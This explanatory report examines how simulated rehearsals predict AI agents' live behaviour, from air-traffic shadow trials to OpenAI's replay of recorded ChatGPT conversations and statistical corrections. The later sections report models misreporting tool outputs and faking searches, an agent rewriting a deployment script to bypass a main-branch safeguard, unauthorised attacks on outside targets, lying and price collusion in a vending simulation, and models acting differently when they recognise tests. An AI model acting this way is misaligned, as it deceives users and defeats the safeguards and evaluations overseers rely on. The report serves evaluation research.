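The project was due to finish in 2026, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. By early December of that year, it did not appear to have published any result from a live shadow trial, and it is unclear whether one has taken place. There is therefore no public evidence yet of how well Bluebird's exam results predict an agent's performance on live traffic.

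### Traffic that a controller has already sorted out

Researchers could instead leave out the twin and run the agent in plain shadow mode, comparing its suggestions with the controller's instructions.

Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths. The controller turns one early, while the agent suggests waiting. At the next radar update the aircraft is already turning, and the conflict soon disappears, so the agent never has to deal with the two aircraft it would have left too close together. It might suggest waiting every time and still see only safely separated traffic, because a skilled controller keeps resolving the conflicts.

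Plain shadow mode can also make a good agent look worse than it is. For example, an agent may plan to turn one aircraft now and let another climb two minutes later. If the controller turns the second aircraft instead, the rest of the agent's plan no longer makes sense, and the agent has to plan again from the controller's half-finished solution.

### 99% agreement over 100 steps

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much harm this limitation could conceal in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), a paper on programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome, and ε is the probability that the agent departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations the expert creates. Once the agent is in charge, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The result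 also holds for agents that learn in other ways.

Until the agent makes its first error, it stays in situations the expert could have reached, so ε describes how likely it is to go wrong. After an error, it may enter situations the expert never reaches, where nobody has measured its performance. In the worst case, every remaining step then has a loss of 1. The chances of an error at each step add up to Tε, and an error can spoil at most T steps, which gives T × Tε.

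If an agent agrees with a controller on 99 of 100 instructions, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 100² × 0.01, or 100. But each step adds a loss of at most 1, so the total over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The bound therefore doesn't rule out even the worst possible run.

An agent could score well in shadow mode and still control traffic badly. One that always gets the first of 100 instructions wrong but agrees with the controller on the other 99 would score 99%, because the controller's first instruction takes effect and the traffic stays normal. If the agent were in charge, it would begin every run with the error and might never recover.

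Errors that are spread evenly do less damage. With a 1% chance of error at every step, 63% of runs would contain at least one. If the first error spoiled that step and every later one, a run would have about 37 spoiled steps on average. To guarantee no more than one extra spoiled step per run, the agent would need 99.99% agreement. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 matching instructions in a row, if errors are independent.

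These figures describe a worst case, not a forecast. Many errors in air traffic control are easy to correct, and an aircraft that turns late may only burn a little more fuel. But plain shadow mode provides no evidence about whether the agent would correct its own errors.

### Testing the agent on its own situations

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed how the bound changes when ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself creates. Researchers measure this rate by letting the agent run and asking an expert for the right choice at each step. If an expert who took over after any single error could keep the extra cost to at most u, the agent's extra cost over the whole run is at most uTε.

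If u is 1, the bound is Tε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 1 instead of 100. If an error can't be undone, as with a collision, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. The improvement therefore depends on errors being recoverable, as a late turn usually is.

The agent may also make errors more often in situations its own decisions create. If it matches the controller 99% of the time on the controller's traffic but only 90% of the time on traffic it has directed itself, Tε is 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger, adds the expert's answers for such situations to the agent's training data so it can learn to recover.

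In the digital twin, the agent's instructions move digital aircraft, so the agent has to handle the situations its own decisions create. Nobody would let an untested agent do this with real aircraft. Controllers can watch, question the agent's decisions, take over an aircraft and replay the run. But the simulator now produces both the situations and the consequences of any errors.

Pepper and colleagues checked the simulator's predictions against a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the required vertical separation. The simulator could therefore show two aircraft passing safely when the real ones would have come too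 close, or the reverse. Running the same traffic many times with different rates of descent would show how often an agent's plan fails, provided the range of rates is realistic.

The simulation also leaves out how other controllers would react. If an agent delivers an aircraft to the next sector at an awkward height, a real controller there might move other traffic out of the way. Replayed aircraft keep to their recorded paths, much as prices in a paper-trading account don't respond to the agent's orders. The twin lets people run the neighbouring sectors, but that takes up controllers' time. Emergencies such as radio failures still have to be set up manually. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses.

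Simulator error also complicates the comparison planned for the live trial, because the agent would direct simulated aircraft while the controller directed real ones. If the simulated aircraft climbed slightly too fast, the agent would look more efficient than it was. Researchers could run the controller's recorded instructions through the same simulator, and the twin has a mode for this. But the controller timed those instructions for the real aircraft and would have changed them if one had climbed more slowly. A fairer comparison would have controllers direct the same simulated traffic themselves.

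### When several instructions are acceptable

An agreement rate is the share of decisions on which the agent and the human made the same choice. Researchers can calculate it without a simulator, but a low rate doesn't always mean the agent is wrong. A controller can often separate two aircraft by turning either one or by keeping one lower. If three options were equally good and controllers picked among them at random, two excellent controllers would agree only a third of the time. An agent that agreed with them equally often might be just as good. Researchers therefore need to know how often controllers agree with each other on the same traffic.

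Even the same controller doesn't always make the same choice. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two UK operations rooms. A controller may use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster when working with a familiar, experienced colleague, but work more cautiously and formally with a newly qualified one. An agent that matches the controller's choices in one style will disagree with those made in the other.

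A high agreement rate can be just as misleading, because controllers spend much of their time waiting. Radar data arrives about every six seconds, so a 30-minute exercise contains 300 updates. If the controller gives 30 instructions, each at a different update, an agent that never gives any will agree with the controller at the other 270, or 90%. As with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, the score rewards inaction. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the moments when either the agent or the controller acted, and by allowing for small differences in timing. They also need to examine each disagreement, since one instruction that sends two aircraft to the same height matters more than 30 harmless differences in route.

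Researchers can also ask controllers whether they find the agent's choices acceptable. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud while Hawk and Falcon directed simulated traffic. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching it up. The controllers thought this didn't matter, because the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and gained one nautical mile every five minutes. They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. Neither choice was dangerous, but the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

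Such judgements can pick up poor technique that an outcome measure would miss, but they have their own biases. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent after it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Controllers may also prefer familiar methods, even though an unfamiliar one might save fuel. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques taught on the course than Hawk's did. Showing controllers unlabelled replays of human and agent runs would at least stop them marking a run down because an agent produced it.

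### The US planning tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, in September 2026. SMART combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). It has a different job from Bluebird's agents. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a planning system that predicts traffic and helps the agency and airlines agree on routes and departure times. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to *Flying*.

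There appears to be no public account of a shadow run before the launch, although the FAA may have done one without announcing it. It had little time, since the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) announced the contract with the developer, Air Space Intelligence, on 22 June, three months before the launch. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes an airline's use of the company's technology, so the company did have some live experience. But the FAA has to coordinate the flights of many competing airlines, which is a different task from planning one airline's flights.

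Zawodny (2026) reported in *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports* that SMART would start at the three main airports around Washington and Baltimore before a wider rollout. This limited start resembles a live pilot, though flights at these airports carry real passengers from the first day. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about the rollout but said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

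A shadow run would suit some of SMART's work better than a controller's. The FAA could store the tool's forecasts for a few weeks and compare them with the traffic and weather that followed. As with the hospital warnings, the FAA would have to allow for delays that its managers had prevented. To test the tool's recommendations, it would also need to know how airlines would respond to new routes and departure times, which it can't learn from old schedules.

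## Chat assistants: new models tested on recorded conversations

A company that runs a chat assistant has recordings of what millions of people asked it. Before releasing a new model, the company can run the model on those recordings and check its answers. OpenAI's researchers described an early version of this test, called production evaluations, in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then compared forecasts for three ChatGPT models with the models' behaviour in real use.

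### An answer nobody receives

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT for a letter to his landlord about a broken boiler. The assistant asks how long the heating has been off, the tenant answers "nine days", and the assistant writes the letter. To test a new model, the researchers pick one of the tenant's messages at random and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, which the tenant never sees. A second language model, the grader, checks the reply for 20 kinds of fault, such as inventing a tool's output or helping someone plan violence.

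The share of test replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will appear after release. The same grader then checks a sample of the released model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair but can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented tool outputs, the two rates could match even though both are half the true rate.

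Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They removed identifying details and left out Enterprise accounts, employees, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles, for example, a firm's spreadsheets.

### Forecasts compared with real use

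The researchers tested GPT-5.4 by replaying users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The table shows seven of the 20 faults, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
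| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool outputs three times as often as GPT-5.2 was almost exactly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 faults, including eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model would prefer forecasts that were too high.

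OpenAI already tested new models on "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong concerned extremist content, where they had found no failures and so predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

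A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, and replay didn't beat this assumption overall. Replay did better on eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but before the release a reviewer can't tell which faults those will be, only which forecasts differ a lot from the old model's rates. Eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed that much, and in five of those cases the rate moved in the predicted direction.

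The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved replay. The team later found and corrected two errors in the figures it was using for comparison, which made replay look slightly worse. Because it made these corrections after seeing the results, the team doesn't treat replay's advantage over the challenging prompts as confirmed.

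### One new fault, found in hindsight

The last fault in the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations from this period. They later ran an automated search over replayed GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that the search would have exposed the fault before release. This is one success, tested in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

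For GPT-5.4, the forecast for the same fault was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay software. That software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

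The software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask, but fixing it also makes the forecasts harder to check. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, OpenAI said it had changed the replay too much to check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The median error from the software alone was still 1.5.

Replay also misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none.

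Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The test still correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 64% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

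### Why the replay stops after one reply

Suppose the new model replies with the tenant's letter, without a question about how long the heating has been off. The user's next recorded message is still "nine days", which answers a question from the original conversation. As in shadow mode, the researchers don't see how the user would have responded to the new reply.

Replay can also miss behavior that develops gradually, because the old model wrote the assistant's earlier messages. If a new model would slowly encourage a lonely user to depend on it, replay tests it on conversations in which a more reserved model wrote those messages. This may explain why the forecast for emotional dependence was three times too low, but faulty replay software could also have caused the error.

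Williams and colleagues tried simulating several further turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Those estimates cover all ChatGPT conversations together, so the extra turns might still make a difference in the few long conversations where a fault develops gradually.

### Giving old conversations different weights

Statisticians can estimate how a new model would have done from records of an old one without simulating any users. They reweight the records, so that a conversation counts for more if the new model would have been more likely to act as the old one did, and for less if it would have been less likely:

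weight = (new model's chance of taking the recorded action) / (old model's chance of taking it)

Suppose the old assistant asked a question first in 20% of conversations and wrote the letter at once in the other 80%, while the new one would ask first in 60%. Each recorded conversation in which the old assistant asked first gets a weight of 60/20, or 3, and each of the others gets 40/80, or 0.5. If 80% of the users who were asked a question were satisfied and 50% of the others were, the old assistant satisfied 56% overall. The estimate for the new one is 0.2 × 3 × 80% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50%, or 68%.

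This estimate uses only real users' reactions. It is valid only if the old assistant sometimes did whatever the new one would do, and if users react to the new assistant's questions as they did to the old one's.

In a longer exchange, the conversation's weight is the product of the ratios for each turn. If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 10 turns, the conversation gets a weight of 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, and one annoyed user counts as much as 59,049 users with a weight of 1. With the percentages above, conversations with a question in every turn would make up 0.6% of the new assistant's ten-turn conversations but only about one in 10 million of the old one's, so the records would probably contain none. A typical old conversation, with two questions in ten turns, would have a weight of about 0.04.

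The average squared weight in this example doubles with every turn, so the estimate becomes less precise as conversations get longer. Records of 1.3 million ten-turn conversations would give roughly the same precision as 1,300 conversations with the new assistant, and the same number of 20-turn records would give the precision of about one. Researchers can cap the weights at, say, 100, but this would undercount the conversations most typical of the new assistant.

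Real replies also vary far more than a choice between asking and writing allows. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the new model were 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 300-token reply, that single reply would have a weight of over two million. Researchers would therefore have to sort replies into a few kinds and assume that users react alike to every reply of the same kind.

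Replay needs no such weights for the next reply, because the new model writes it. Williams and colleagues suggest using weights for another purpose, to estimate rare faults. If risky conversations made up 1% of the total, researchers could make them half of the replay, then count each risky one as 0.02 of a conversation and each ordinary one as 1.98. The researchers set these proportions, so they know the weights exactly, and the weights don't grow with the length of the conversation.

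### Replaying an agent that uses tools

A model may need only the conversation so far to write a chat reply, but a coding agent can call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. If the old model opened one file and the new model opens another, the recorded result can't be used for the new call. Letting an unreleased model act on the live system instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

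Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model supply the tool results, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This tool simulator could read the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from that moment, look up results from other tasks, and consult network services without changing them. A third model acted as judge, comparing the real continuation of a task with the simulated one and trying to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, so a different judge might have picked correctly more often.

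The replay of employees' coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees using the model. OpenAI (2026) then replayed 54,218 tasks to test the next model, GPT-6 Astra, and found 34 such actions, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

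In one of the 34, a safeguard allowed only code from the project's main branch to go live, and Astra rewrote the script to make an exception. How far an agent goes in such a case can depend on the error messages it receives, which the simulator generated here. OpenAI also cautions that employees' coding tasks differ from those of outside customers.

### Recognising a test

Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, because the user's messages are real. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, or thinking about how it will be graded or monitored.

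| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, such as sabotage | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

When asked, the model identified nearly every AIME problem as a test, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving one. Its ability to spot a test therefore doesn't mean that it reasons about being tested while working. Its judgements seemed to rest mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

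Replays of coding tasks are easier to recognise as tests. In the 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Both models got the same tasks and the same kind of simulated tools, so the difference between them is probably due more to the models than to the replay. Several different models produced the original runs, so OpenAI considers its judge a better measure of realism than these rates. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

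Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, placed Astra in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of runs at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

More realistic scenarios may not solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody gives to models yet. If a model has this information, being given such a task is good evidence that it is being tested, however convincing the details are. Replay can't help with those tasks either, because no recordings of them exist.

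Other developers now make similar comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use, but cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers used the internal activity of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

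### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in rehearsal won't carry over to live use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites some evidence for this concern, from studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. But that link could arise even if recognising a test doesn't change how a model behaves, because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

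Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about testing in the models' reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem instead adjusted the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

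The same review gives evidence that recognizing a test often has little effect on how a model behaves. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. The replay of coding tasks also supports this. Astra took 53% fewer seriously unwanted actions than GPT-5.6 Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested.

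The more often a model recognises tests, the more misbehaviour those tests could miss. Suppose a model never misbehaves in the tests it recognises and behaves normally in the rest. If it recognises half of them, its true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured rate, and if it recognises 99%, the true rate is 100 times the measured rate. The share of runs in which Astra mentioned being tested in Apollo's scenarios would imply the smaller correction, while the share of tests that GPT-5.2 could identify when asked would imply the larger. The right correction depends on how often a model recognises a test without saying so and changes its behaviour as a result, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote there better than earlier models could.

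Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it has detected that its simulated actions have no consequences. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that a scenario was artificial. It tended to treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation in which it should play along.

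Andon Labs saw similar reasoning when Claude Fable 5 ran the simulated business in Vending-Bench 2. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It lied and colluded on prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had thought nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the acts that were easiest to detect.

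According to Astra's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. Astra may have followed the more explicit rules because it took them seriously, or because it was treating the exercise as a game and following the game's rules.

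If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a target as simulated, these runs are weak evidence that it would attack a real one. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions. A model that makes this mistake in live use could do real damage.

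## What a reviewer can infer from a rehearsal that went well

A refund agent that succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated claims has done well in rehearsal. Its live success rate could still be very different, for any of five reasons:

- Too few runs: part of the score was luck.
- A different counterparty: real suppliers, customers or markets don't respond as the rehearsed ones did.
- Missing effects of the agent's own actions: the rehearsal gives the counterparty no way to respond to something the agent does.
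- An agent that behaves differently: live use changes its software, its data or, if it can recognise a test, its conduct.
- A different measure of success: the rehearsal counts something other than what the firm wants.

The table shows which of these probably mattered most in each case. It rests on judgement, because no study varied all five.

| Case | Main source of the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
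| Customer service (τ-bench) | Different counterparty | The agent and the automatic check stayed the same when people replaced the simulator |
| Medical advice | Different counterparty | People left out symptoms and didn't use correct suggestions |
| Vending | Missing effects of the agent's actions | Nothing the agent wrote could change simulated sales |
| Cryptocurrency trading | Different counterparty | The market of 2026 rewarded different methods from the market of 2025 |
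| Hospital tools | Missing effects of the agent's actions | Hidden alerts can't change what clinicians do |
| Air traffic control | Not yet known | There is no published live trial |
| Chat assistants | An agent that behaves differently | The replay software didn't match the live product |

A bad measure of success can hide every other problem with a rehearsal, although it wasn't the main problem in any of these cases. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the automatic check, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so their satisfaction gave no indication of whether the agent had done the task. When the researchers impaired an agent, for example by cutting its conversations short, its success rate fell from 66% to 5% while satisfaction hardly moved. A language-model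 judge did better when it could see the agent's tool calls and was told to consider whether the agent had resolved the problem. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, compared with only 20% of the ones the judge accepted.

### No failures in 300 runs

If an agent fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 300 runs, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%. A reviewer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large n, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs would lower it to about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit for those runs from 1% to about 1.6%.

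Repeated runs are often not independent. The 300 runs might consist of 30 briefs with ten runs each. If the agent always passes or always fails a given brief, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The simulated patients in the Oxford study came close to this pattern. If the automatic check catches only half of all failures, 300 clean runs put the true failure rate below 2%, not 1%.

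The limit also applies only to the population in the rehearsal. Suppose the simulated customers resemble 95% of real ones, and the other 5% try to trick the agent. If the agent fails with half of them, its live failure rate is at least 2.5%. Another 30,000 runs with the same simulated customers would not reveal this.

### Small errors over many steps

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still give a badly wrong total score. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh named in their work on reinforcement learning, bounds that error. A simple version assumes that a task has T steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and that at each step the simulator's response differs from the real one with probability at most ε, whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent does next.

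The simulated run and the real run stay identical until the first mismatch. By step t, the simulator has responded t − 1 times, so the chance that the runs have already parted is at most (t − 1)ε. After that, the scores can differ by up to 1 point at every step. Adding these up gives:

difference in expected total score ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = ε × T(T − 1)/2

If ε is 0.1%, the difference is at most about 5 points over 100 steps and 20 points over 200, so doubling the length quadruples the limit. Ross and Bagnell's bound for shadow mode grows the same way, but it concerns the agent's errors, not the simulator's.

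Many tasks are scored only at the end, as a success or failure. For these tasks, the simulated and live success rates can differ by no more than the chance that the two runs diverge at some point, which is at most ε times the number of responses. If a simulated supplier writes ten replies and each has a 2% chance of a mismatch, the simulated success rate could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

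This is a worst case, because many odd replies don't change the outcome. Nobody can calculate ε for moves that no agent has yet tried on a real counterparty, so the lemma rarely gives a reviewer a usable guarantee. It is still a reason to keep the simulated part of a test short. Andon Labs' copies of a business at a real moment and OpenAI's replay of a single reply both do this.

### Correcting a simulated score with 100 live cases

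Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few live results to correct a large number of simulated ones. For example, the firm lets its refund agent handle 100 real claims, then rebuilds each of them in the simulator. The agent succeeds in 78 of the rebuilt claims and 64 of the real ones. The simple correction takes the average difference between live and simulated results on these pairs and adds it to the score from the 1,000 other simulated claims:

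78% + (64% − 78%) = 64%

The live claims alone would give the same estimate, because the paired claims happened to be as easy for the agent in simulation as the other 1,000. If the agent had succeeded in 82 of the rebuilt claims, the live claims would have been easier than usual, and the estimate would be 78% + (64% − 82%), or 60%. Pooling all the results without a correction would give 76.7%, which would be wrong despite its small margin of error.

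The correction removes the simulator's bias but can make the estimate less precise. For the 100 live claims alone, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.64 × 0.36/100), or 0.048, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 73% for the live success rate.

How much the simulator helps depends on whether it succeeds and fails on the same claims as the live agent. Suppose 56 claims succeed both ways, 22 only in simulation, 8 only live and 14 neither way. The correlation between the paired outcomes is then about 0.3. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the simple correction is:

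(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.78 × 0.22 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.48 × 0.414)/100 + (0.78 × 0.22)/1,000 ≈ 0.0030

Here 0.48 is the standard deviation of a single live result, and 0.414 is that of a single simulated result. The standard error is about 0.055, which is worse than the 0.048 from ignoring the simulator.

A weight fixes this. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of the method that multiplies the simulator's contribution by a number λ:

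estimate = live average + λ × (average of the 1,000 simulated claims − average of the 100 rebuilt claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the live results. The best value is the covariance of the paired outcomes divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the simulated ones, where n is the number of pairs and N the number of other simulated runs. In this example it is 0.0597/(1.1 × 0.1716), or about 0.32. The standard error falls to 0.046, the same as from about 109 live claims, so the simulated runs add as much precision as about nine more live claims would.

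| Correlation between paired outcomes | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, best weight | Live claims that would be as precise on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 180 |

With success rates of 78% in simulation and 64% live, the correlation between simulated and live outcomes can't exceed about 0.71, even if the agent succeeds in simulation on every claim where it succeeds live. At these rates, 100 live claims plus 1,000 simulated ones can't be as informative as 200 live claims.

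The firm also has to estimate the best weight from its 100 pairs, which reduces the gain. It can estimate the weight on one half of the pairs and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves. For normally distributed results, Mani and colleagues show that this method beats the live results alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of pairs. The threshold is 0.14 for 100 pairs and 0.35 for 20. Successes and failures aren't normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues suggest the formula as a rule of thumb. A firm with only 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.3 would probably do better to ignore its simulator.

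Simulating each paired case many times can raise the correlation, because averaging removes luck from the simulated results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for a robot arm that picks up toy food and kitchen items. For one control program, the correlation was 0.72 and the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for the second program, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

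The live cases must also be a random sample of those the agent will handle. If staff give it only easy claims, the corrected estimate will apply only to easy claims. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. A firm that deliberately includes extra hard cases can still use the results if it weights those cases back to their usual share.

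### The right order at the wrong level

A firm that has already decided to use an agent may only need to know which of two versions is better. A simulator could rank them correctly even if it overstates both scores. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested this with five systems that control a cheap robot arm. Each system attempted the same 45 tasks, such as placing one object between two others, in simulation and on the real arm.

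| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 120. But the simulated success rates were 9 to 31 points too high. Subtracting the average gap of about 21 points from each simulated score would predict a real success rate below 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%. The order of GR00T and π<sub>0.5</sub> is uncertain, because they were only three successes apart on the real arm.

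Other robot simulators have had mixed results. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned model to generate what the robot's cameras would see, ranked eight control programs in nearly the same order as a real-world leaderboard (rank correlation 0.97). Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which an established simulator, SIMPLER, agreed only weakly with the real ranking. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that such agreement depends on which programs are tested. A simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a program that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

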